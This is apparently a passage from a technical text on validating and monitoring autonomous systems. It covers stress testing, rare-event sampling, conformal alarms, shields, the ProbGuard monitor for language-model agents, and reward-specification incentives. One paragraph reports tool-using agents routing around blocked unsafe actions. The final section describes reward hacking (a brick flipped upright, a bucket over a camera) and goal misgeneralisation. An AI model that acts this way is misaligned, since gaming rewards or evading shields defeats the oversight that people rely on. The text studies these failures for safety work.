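An example of a failure may mean little, because a simulator can make almost any car crash, for instance by having an oncoming driver swerve into its lane at the last moment. The most likely failure is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix, but its probability can be far below the total probability of failure. Suppose one failing scenario has a probability of one in a million, and 5,000 others each have a probability of one in ten million. The total is then about one in 2,000, and the most likely scenario accounts for 0.2% of it.

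### Searching with an adversary

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing (AST) in 2015 as a way to look for the most likely failure. The search is itself an MDP, but its agent controls the surroundings instead of the car. At each step, the agent chooses a disturbance x, such as a sensor error or a movement by another driver, and receives a reward:

- log p(x | s) for each step before the end, where p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance in state s
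- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance by which the car missed

The miss distance lets the agent learn from harmless runs, because it measures how close each one came to a collision. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failing runs the most likely one earns the highest reward. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if its camera misses them in five successive images, and each miss has an independent probability of 0.07. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −13.3. Suppose the car also hits a pedestrian if they run out, which has a probability of 0.001, and the camera misses them twice. The sum for this second failure is −12.2, which is higher, so the agent should come to prefer it.

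*Adaptive Stress Testing* describes how AST was used to test prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system from the previous section. The software was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a comparison with equal computing time, plain simulation found none. Some of the three-aircraft encounters exposed a flaw that the developers already knew about, in which conflicting messages led the system to give all three aircraft the same climb rate.

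The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then chose the pilots' movements. Many of the failures required a pilot to manoeuvre against an instruction or to climb suddenly into another aircraft's path. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make such mistakes less likely.

A variant of AST runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths to a near collision with ACAS X but not with the older TCAS, and 39 the other way round. In some of the 28, ACAS X alerted later, which normally avoids needless alerts but leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing fast.

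*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and used deep reinforcement learning for the search, which found more likely failures. The early demonstrations used simple driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck's planner in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead. The disturbance was an error in that vehicle's perceived position. They compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the errors that brought the truck closest to a collision. Both methods had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation below.

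| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

AST produced many more collisions, but they were much less likely, even though the method is meant to find the most likely failure. Its agent had settled on a narrow pattern of errors and pushed the perceived position the wrong way for a while before each collision. AST therefore returns only the most likely failure it finds, and another method or setting may find a likelier one. The diffusion-based runs included nine collisions. In four of them, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so only the other five count as failures of the planner.

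### Importance sampling

A tester who makes failures more frequent can still estimate their true probability by correcting for the change. In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q instead of the real-world distribution p, and gives each scenario x the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. This estimate is correct on average if q can produce every failure that p can.

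Suppose dense fog occurs on one drive in 1,000, and a simulated car hits a pedestrian on 2% of foggy drives and never otherwise. The true probability of a collision is 0.00002 per drive. In 10,000 plain runs, the tester expects 0.2 collisions and will probably see none. If the tester instead sets half the runs in fog, about 100 of them end in a collision, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 0.00002, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 5 million runs for the same accuracy.

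The method can give a very inaccurate estimate if the tester is wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the car also fails on one clear drive in 100,000, perhaps because of low sun, which raises the true probability to 0.00003. The tester, convinced that fog is the problem, spends only 1% of the runs on clear drives. In 999 out of 1,000 such campaigns, no clear drive fails and the estimate is about 0.00002, a third too low. In the remaining one, a single failure with a weight of 99.9 pushes the estimate to about 0.01, more than 300 times too high. The average over all campaigns is correct, but a tester who runs only one will probably get an estimate that is too low, and may get one that is far too high.

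*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and studies it in language models, where the rare event might be a harmful reply. For a fixed prompt, the model supplies p, so testers don't have to guess how likely each reply is. To estimate the rate of such events in ordinary use, they still need to know which prompts people send.

One protection is to keep drawing part of the sample from p. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, explains this "defensive mixture". If half the runs come from p, no weight can exceed 2, so one unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate. The article summarises *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich and colleagues, 2026), which derives an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a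 chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, after a finite number of runs. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a drone, these limits were tighter than those from plain simulation.

### The cross-entropy method

The best proposal would be p restricted to the failures, as Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, note. Every run would then fail, and every weight would equal the failure probability itself. But constructing that distribution requires knowing the answer already. The cross-entropy method approaches it in stages. The tester picks a family of distributions, draws a sample, keeps the runs that came closest to failure, and refits the distribution to them. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the new centre is the weighted average of the runs kept:

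new centre = Σ w(xᵢ) × xᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

Suppose the error in a measured position is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the car fails if the error exceeds 4.75 metres, which has a probability of about one in a million. The tester draws 1,000 errors per round and uses the largest 100 to choose the centre of the distribution for the next round. The centre moves from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.8 metres, where about half the runs fail. The 1,000 runs in the fourth round estimate the failure probability with a relative error of about 7%. This method uses 4,000 runs in total, while plain simulation would need about 180 million for the same relative error.

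Now suppose that an error below −4.75 metres is just as dangerous. The true probability doubles, but samples centred on 4.8 metres will almost never include these new failures, so the estimate stays at one in a million and still looks precise. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures form separate clusters. A mixture of normal distributions can cover more than one cluster, but only if the early samples reach all of them.

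### Accelerated driving tests

Weighting is harder for driving because a run has many steps and its weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all of them. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore let simulated traffic behave naturally except at a few critical moments, when a neural network may make a nearby vehicle do something dangerous. They trained the network only on those moments, discarding more than 99% of the steps.

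In a highway simulation, the method needed about 91,000 runs on average to estimate a crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million for plain simulation. Feng and colleagues checked the weighted crash rate against 234 million runs in natural traffic. At the rate they reported, those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could not have revealed an error much smaller than 30%. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 runs were enough. Another version, in which the network learned from the traffic it was controlling, produced more and more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate.

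Researchers from the same group later simulated whole urban trips. *TeraSim* (2025) put the crash rate of Autoware, an open-source driving system, at 4.16 per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, estimated 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The ratio is lower mostly because the later paper uses a higher human crash rate, 3.00 per million miles instead of 1.86.

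The 2026 tests also found specific faults in Autoware. It sometimes froze in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular angle and distance, and its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic signals. The simulator gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it, so these findings concern only planning, and the crash rate does not account for errors such as a camera missing a pedestrian.

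### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, AST found no near collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* points out that in these cases, either no near collision was possible from the starting position or the search missed it. Plain simulation is less efficient but easier to interpret. By the 3/p rule, the truck's 2,000 runs without a collision support a failure probability below 0.15%, given the simulator and the assumed errors. Finding no collision in 2,000 AST runs would not support such a limit, because AST does not sample from a fixed, known distribution.

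When coverage is known, a tester can state an upper limit on the failure probability in each region. Suppose 5,000 runs in fog and another 5,000 in ordinary driving all pass. The fog runs limit the failure probability in fog to 0.0006, and since only one drive in 1,000 is foggy, fog adds at most 0.0000006 to the overall limit. The ordinary runs limit the failure probability elsewhere to about 0.0006, so ordinary driving adds about a thousand times as much as fog. The overall limit therefore depends almost entirely on ordinary driving, which the tester did not target.

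Researchers usually run far fewer tests on real vehicles than in simulation. Liu and colleagues put a Tesla through ten cases on a test track, with a dummy car or a dummy child in its way, and it passed all ten. They ran these tests to show that the procedure works outside simulation. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, passing all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

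### The simulation gap

All these estimates depend on the simulator and on the assumed distribution p. In the earlier example, position errors had a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the true figure is 1.2 metres, the probability of an error above 4.75 metres is 37 times as high, and more simulation with the wrong figure will never reveal this. With importance sampling, a tester who has kept the runs can check how much such an assumption matters by recomputing the weights for a different p, without new simulations, as long as the old samples cover the new distribution well.

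Researchers can check a simulator by comparing it with road data. Liu and colleagues found that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021, and that the mix of crash types was similar to Ann Arbor's. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic in one important respect. But official statistics usually omit unreported crashes, and if these records do too, the simulated drivers may be too careful. The comparison also covers people reacting to other people, and they may behave differently around a driverless car. Liu and colleagues had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulation, and they regard the gap between simulation and reality as one of the field's most significant challenges.

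Warner and colleagues treat p as a specification rather than an estimate of the truck's real sensor errors. They set a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That seems reasonable for the size of the errors but not for their timing. The noise model treats the errors at each step as independent, which is the same mistake as treating a camera's successive misses as independent. A misaligned sensor that shifts every position to the left by at least one standard deviation is a fairly ordinary fault. Over 50 steps, the model gives such a run of errors a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, so a search would treat it as practically impossible.

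An analyst can in principle bound the gap between the simulated and true failure probabilities, as with errors in a model checker's transition probabilities. To support a claimed failure probability of one in a million, however, the simulator's probabilities would have to be within one in a million of the true ones, and showing that from observed frequencies would take about as much real driving as testing the car directly. A bound on the ratio is more useful for rare events. If no failing scenario is more than ten times as likely on the road as in the simulator, the true failure probability is at most ten times the simulated one. To justify the factor of ten, the analyst needs data on the rare scenarios and has to assume that the simulator includes every way the car can fail.

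## How can risk be judged and limited while a system runs?

The failure rates in the previous sections are averages over many journeys, but a car also has information about its current conditions. If fog comes down, or the camera's images stop resembling the training data, the risk of missing a pedestrian rises, and a car that detects the change can slow down. To do this, it needs signals of how reliable its learned components are at that moment, and a rule for acting on those signals.

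### Confidence scores

The simplest signal is the score that a neural network gives its own output. A planner can use this score as a probability only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Suppose a car brakes when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 4.8%, as in the first section. If pedestrians appear in 6% of the images that its network scores at 3%, the car drives on when it should brake.

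Researchers often measure such errors by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the outputs by score, divide them into bins, and average the gap between score and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − average scoreᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of outputs in bin i and N is the total. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six kinds of image classifier. Earlier studies had mostly found networks to be overconfident, but the three newest ones were underconfident on ordinary images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older network was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of only 0.038. Better accuracy therefore does not guarantee better scores.

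Engineers can correct the scores after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data, which changes the scores but not which answer ranks highest. This cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. But a correction that suits the held-out data may not suit other data. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images heavily, every correction they tried left another new network, EVA, worse calibrated than no correction. At the strongest level of corruption, temperature scaling added 0.034 to EVA's ECE. This is probably because the correction raises an underconfident network's scores, while the corruption lowers its accuracy.

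Monte Carlo dropout provides another signal. A neural network processes the same image several times with random parts switched off, and if the outputs vary widely, its prediction is uncertain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance include this signal, along with the current weather and light, in the Bayesian network for their self-parking car.

### Detecting distribution shift

A shift detector checks whether current inputs resemble the training data. SafeML is a collection of such checks that work with any classifier. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes how a SafeML monitor gathers recent inputs in a buffer and measures their statistical distance from the training data. If the distance is below a threshold the user has set, the system accepts the classifier's output.

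One such measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. For two samples of numbers of equal size, an analyst can calculate it by sorting both, pairing the values in order and averaging the differences. Suppose four pixels from the training data have brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four pixels from a dark image have 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The differences are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, so the distance is 0.35.

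Whether 0.35 is large depends on how much ordinary samples vary, so the monitor draws many random samples from the training data and measures the distance of each. The p-value is the share of these samples that lie at least as far away as the new image. A low p-value means a distance this large would be rare without a shift.

How well the test works depends on which features it compares. If it uses only the distribution of brightness, it cannot distinguish an image of a road sign from the same image with its pixels shuffled, which no classifier could recognize. It may also flag a change in brightness that does not impair the classifier.

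Frequent testing can also cause frequent false alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied five times a second, produces one every 20 seconds on average. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) discusses sequential tests that limit the probability of any false alarm over the whole run. Its evaluation used a version that runs on only a sliding window of data and lacks this guarantee, so the alarm thresholds had to come from simulation.

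### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score of any quality into an alarm with a known average error rate. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) applied it to test flights in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. In these flights, a pilot performs a rudder manoeuvre in an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm should sound at least a quarter of a second before that.

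Feldman and colleagues simulated aircraft with random handling until they had 50 unsafe flights. For each, they took the data from a quarter of a second before the limit, predicted the aircraft's next state, and scored that prediction by whether it lay closer to known unsafe states or to safe ones. A low score means danger. The alarm sounds when the score of the current flight is no higher than the k-th smallest of the N calibration scores, where

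k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and ε is the acceptable miss rate. The brackets mean rounding up. For a miss rate of 10% and N = 50, k is 46. The guarantee for the score s of a new unsafe flight is

P(s ≤ k-th smallest score) ≥ k/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

If nothing distinguishes the new unsafe flight from the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 46 with a probability of at least 46/51, or about 90%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, even if the score separates unsafe flights from safe ones poorly, but the alarm then also sounds on many safe flights.

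The argument assumes exchangeability. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines random quantities as exchangeable if no reordering changes their joint distribution. I.i.d. trials meet this condition, but successive images from one drive usually do not, which is a reason to calibrate on whole runs. Feldman and colleagues built ten monitors and tested them on 500 simulated flights, and the average miss rate stayed below the target. Calibration and test flights came from the same simulator, so the assumption held by construction. It would fail for a real aircraft whose handling lay outside the simulated range.

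The 90% detection rate is an average over possible calibration samples, so a particular monitor may do worse. With 50 independent calibration runs and a target miss rate of 10%, about one monitor in nine has a true miss rate above 15%. The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If a tenth of unsafe events happen in fog and the rest in clear weather, an alarm that catches 18% of unsafe events in fog and 98% in clear weather still catches 90% overall. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that engineers can obtain a separate guarantee for a large group such as fog, which here would require enough unsafe runs in fog.

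*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual input without further assumptions. When inputs are continuous measurements, the calibration data almost never include the exact input the system now faces. Without an assumption that similar inputs behave alike, the system could meet such a guarantee only by sounding the alarm nearly every time.

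A user also needs to know which error the guarantee limits, which depends on the runs used for calibration. Feldman and colleagues calibrated on unsafe runs, so their guarantee limits missed dangers. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a robot monitor calibrated on successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

When the distribution shifts, the runs are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. One remedy is to reweight the calibration runs. If fog made up 1% of those runs but 20% of current driving, each foggy run should count 20 times. Reweighting requires a good estimate of this ratio, and 50 calibration runs may include no fog. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman et al., 2026) instead uses a generative model to produce data for the new environment, with an allowance for the model's errors. The resulting plans were safe under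 several shifts in simulation, but the guarantee holds only if the allowance is large enough.

### From signals to a live risk estimate

To judge how much danger a car is in, a Bayesian network can combine a shift flag with the car's speed, its distance from other vehicles and the state of its other sensors, all of which also affect the risk. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) presents such a network for a simulated platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven one at close range. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and a SafeML monitor compares each image with the training images of the sign that the neural network reported. The monitor computes the Wasserstein distance separately for red, green and blue, and raises a flag if the p-value for any colour is 0.01 or less.

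One node in the Bayesian network combines the flag with whether the vehicle is obeying the speed limit it has read. Other nodes represent the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance measurements. These nodes determine the probabilities of six system states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the critical state, the vehicle stops relying on the sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. The table shows three of the six states.

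| Shift flag | Speed compared with the limit read | Fully safe | Elevated risk | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not raised | Below | 42.5% | 15.1% | 4.1% |
| Not raised | Above | 10.2% | 31.8% | 4.0% |
| Raised | Below | 2.4% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Raised | Above | 3.0% | 17.6% | 42.5% |

When the monitor raised a flag, the probability of the critical state was 54%, compared with 4% when it did not, although speed and distance were acceptable in both cases. In one example, the neural network misread a dark, partly hidden 70 km/h sign as 60, and the monitor flagged the error. Without a monitor, the network rated "fully safe" as the most likely state whenever the vehicle was below the detected speed limit, even if the sign had been misread.

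The evidence for the monitor's accuracy is limited. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report ten cases, mostly chosen because the neural network had misread the sign, so they don't show how often the monitor is wrong in ordinary driving. The monitor flagged eight of the cases, but the network had read the sign correctly in two of those. The researchers also acknowledge that the monitor sometimes misses a misreading, and they give the two unflagged cases as examples, but their table lists both signs as correctly read.

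The false alarms may come from the test itself. A single photograph has one kind of lighting, while the training images of a sign include many, so an ordinary photograph may look unusual when the monitor compares it with all of them pooled.

The 54% figure is also less informative than it looks. The ten cases produce only the four rows of probabilities above, because the flag is either up or down and the other conditions stay fixed. An image just unusual enough to raise the flag therefore has the same effect as a black one. The researchers give no data behind the probability tables, so the figure seems to reflect the designers' judgement of how seriously to take a flag.

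Measured error rates would help in judging whether to ignore a sign that the monitor flags. Suppose the neural network misreads 1% of signs, and the monitor flags 90% of misread signs and 3% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged sign is misread is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0297), or about 23%. That may well be high enough to justify ignoring the sign, even though most flags would be false alarms.

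Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, estimated their probabilities from simulation. Their framework uses bow-tie diagrams, which show threats leading to a hazard and the hazard leading to harm, with barriers along each path. For a simulated car that steers by camera and has a radar-based emergency brake, the calculation is

collision rate = rate of obstacles × P(camera control fails) × P(emergency brake fails)

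Both probabilities depend on current conditions. Monitors check the camera for blur, blocked lenses and unfamiliar images, and rain lowers the assumed reliability of the radar. The researchers used 300 simulated scenarios to estimate how these conditions affect the camera barrier.

Over 608 simulated drives, the live estimate predicted the number of collisions better than a constant rate did, even though the constant was the average of the actual results. Estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high. The car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute, so data on failures was easy to collect. For a car that rarely crashes, engineers would need the rare-failure methods from the previous section to fill in the same tables. The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently once the listed conditions are known, so it underestimates the risk if the barriers share a cause of failure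 that the list omits.

### Blocking risky actions

A shield uses risk estimates to restrict what an agent may do. In an MDP, the risk of taking action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × x(s′)

where x(s′) is the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from the next state. For the car approaching a pedestrian in the section on verification, the risk is 0.02 for keeping speed and about 0.0011 for slowing down.

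With an absolute threshold of 0.002, the shield allows slowing down but blocks keeping speed. With a threshold of 0.05, it allows both. With a threshold of 0.001, it allows neither, so it needs another rule, such as allowing the least risky action.

A relative threshold compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one available. Keeping speed is about 18 times as risky as slowing down, so a shield that allows up to ten times the minimum risk blocks keeping speed, and one that allows up to twenty times does not. A relative threshold always allows at least one action, but it restricts the agent less as the minimum risk rises. If the safest action has a risk of 0.2, a limit of ten times the minimum blocks nothing, because no probability can exceed 1.

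A threshold on single actions doesn't limit the risk of a whole journey. The risk calculated for each action assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but it may choose another risky action instead. If every decision carries an immediate risk of 0.002 and the agent makes five decisions a second, the probability of harm within 1,000 decisions, or about three minutes of driving, is 86%.

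*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that computes shields with an absolute threshold and connects them to standard software for training agents. It can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacing choices works with any training method, but it can distort what the agent learns, because the action carried out is not always the one the agent chose.

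The tests of TempestPy used two small grid worlds and averaged five training runs for each setting. In one world, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also learned the task reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. In the other world, the agent has to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent. The shields improved performance in both worlds, but each had an exact model of a small environment. TempestPy represents every state individually, which rules out large models.

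Blocking actions can reduce performance much more in other settings. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of language-model agents that use software tools to carry out transactions. Even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they finished fewer than one task in 20 without a mistake or a safety violation. This is a single study, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, but it suggests that developers should measure how many tasks an agent completes safely as well as how many actions the shield blocks.

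### Predicting the behaviour of language-model agents

A shield needs a model of the environment, which is hard to write for an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a model from records of the agent's past runs. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts to describe each moment, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state in a Markov chain, and the program estimates the transition probabilities by counting. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next 31 times, so the estimated probability is about 17%. The program can add one to the count of every transition that the experts consider feasible, so that it doesn't treat those it hasn't observed as impossible.

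While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt so that it can reconsider. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, using the language model GPT-4o mini and 30 recorded runs per task.

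| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Unsafe runs fell by 38 percentage points and completed tasks by 49, so the setting probably stopped more good runs than bad ones. Warning the agent was a much better trade-off, reducing unsafe runs by 27 points and completed tasks by only 12, although one run in seven was still unsafe. GPT-4o mini is far less capable than today's models, and a different model would need new records and might respond differently to warnings.

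Wang and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. It always gave some warning in the seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. The earliest warnings came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds of warning.

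ProbGuard has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that with enough recorded runs, the calculated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Driving needs 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being checked. With 30 runs each, none of the tested monitors had this guarantee. An error of 0.1 is also large for safety purposes, since the true risk could be 12% when the calculated risk is 2%.

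The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything relevant to what happens next. In the household example, one rule is that the agent must not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes, but the state records only whether the ten minutes have passed. An agent that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state and have the same calculated risk. The state also omits the user's instructions, the agent's plan and anything the agent has just read. Recording more runs would not correct this, because they would all omit the same facts. Adding facts makes the model more faithful, but each one can double the number of states, and the model then needs more runs.

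### Fallbacks, timing and shared failures

All these methods need a safe action for the system to fall back on. Hartsell and colleagues' simulated car can stop, and their underwater vehicle can surface, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Even when a system can stop, stopping may be unsafe. If a household agent leaves the kitchen with the stove on and ProbGuard then halts it, the stove stays on. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. Engineers therefore need to estimate the risk of the fallback as carefully as the risk of continuing.

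In some cars the fallback is a human driver, who may look away from the road but has to take over when asked. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, point out that people often question whether this works, because the car's sensors may not see far enough ahead to give drivers time to understand the situation.

The warning also has to arrive while the fallback can still help. Feldman and colleagues' alarm allows a pilot a quarter of a second to respond, whereas the older aircraft collision system TCAS allows five seconds. ProbGuard takes about 0.1 seconds to assess a driving situation, ten times the notice given by its shortest warning. In ReSonAte, the risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply it lengthen each cycle from 0.02 to 0.22 seconds. At 72 km/h, the car travels 4 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds.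 Hartsell and colleagues also average ReSonAte's risk estimate over 20 cycles to smooth it, so a sudden rise in risk can take more than four seconds to show in full.

A monitor is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the component it checks. Suppose a neural network misreads 1% of signs and its monitor misses a tenth of these errors, so that 0.1% of signs are misread without a flag. If half of the errors come from small stickers that hardly change an image's brightness, a monitor that compares only brightness will miss nearly all of that half, and about 0.5% of signs will be misread without a flag. Engineers should therefore test a monitor on the component's actual mistakes, because a monitor that detects fog or darkness well may still miss them.

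*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines models that keep learning while they run, with monitors that use the same forecast errors the models learn from. Those errors can depend on one another over time, and the learning can strengthen this dependence. The monitor's scores may then stop being exchangeable even if the environment has not changed.

Schneider and colleagues suggest making a simple, conventional safety channel the last line of defence, because engineers can check it by established methods. The radar-based brake in ReSonAte is an example, since it does not use the camera. But in that simulator, rain affects the camera and also makes the radar noisier, so the backup is least reliable in weather when the car is more likely to need it.

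## What can decision theory reveal about an agent's incentives?

The previous sections covered harm from mistakes, such as a camera missing a pedestrian or a monitor missing the camera's error. An agent can also cause harm when every part works as designed, because its planner finds the policy with the highest reward, but the reward does not quite match what the designers wanted. Decision theory can help analysts find such a mismatch before the agent runs, because they can use it to predict how an agent that maximises a given reward will behave.

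### A small error in the reward

Take the car approaching a pedestrian in the section on verification. Its collision probability was 0.02 for keeping speed and 0.001 for slowing down, with a 0.099 probability of having to choose again after slowing down. Suppose the designers want a collision to cost 1,000 and each decision to slow down to cost 14, because it delays the traffic behind. Keeping speed is then worth −20. The value V of always slowing down satisfies

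V = −14 − 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.099V

so V is −15/0.901, or about −16.6, and slowing down is the better policy.

Now suppose the reward counts only collisions that appear in the car's damage reports, and one in five collisions with a pedestrian leaves no damage. A collision then lowers the reward by 800 on average. The expected reward is −16 for keeping speed and −16.4 for always slowing down, so the best policy is to keep speed. The probability of a collision rises from 0.0011 to 0.02, about 18-fold, although the camera, the brakes and the planner all work. Anyone who watched only the reward would see a slight improvement. A model checker would catch the problem, because the new policy exceeds the limit of 0.002 on the probability of a collision.

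Trained systems have exploited errors in how their rewards were specified. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick, so it learned to turn the brick upright and let it fall. Another agent earned reward for seeing few dry tomatoes, so it learned to put a bucket over its head.

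In a related problem, goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct but the agent learns a goal that only happened to fit it during training. One agent trained to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. An analyst may spot the tomato problem by reading the reward function, but not this one.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse objectives with causal influence diagrams, which are influence diagrams whose arrows all represent causes. Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to improve their own decisions, whereas Everitt and colleagues use them to predict the decisions of a system trained to maximise a given utility, often before anyone has numbers to put in the diagram.

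A quantity X has value of information if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing X before it decides. To test whether this is possible, the analyst adds an arrow from X to the decision, treats the decision and everything else the agent observes as known, and looks for an unblocked path from X to a utility node that the decision can affect. If there is no such path, X has no value of information. The path may follow arrows in either direction. A known quantity blocks a path that runs through it, unless it is a common effect of its two neighbours on the path. A common effect blocks the path until the agent observes it or something further downstream. The path then opens because of the "explaining away" pattern described in the first section.

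One of the paper's examples is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the quality of education, and education influences the grade. Gender has no arrow leading towards the grade, so only the school is useful to the model. The model is not given the applicant's race, but its predictions still depend on race through the school.

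Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, produce a different decision if X were different. To check for one, the analyst deletes the arrows from useless observations to the decision and looks for a directed path from X to the decision. The university can remove the path by withholding the school from the predictor. Race then gains value of information, because it now provides information about the grade that the predictor can't get any other way. If someone later adds an input that correlates with race, the predictor will have an incentive to use it.

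An agent may also want to change a quantity X. X has value of control if the agent could do better by setting X itself, even if it has no way to do so. X has an instrumental control incentive if the agent can gain utility by influencing X through its decision. This is possible only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.

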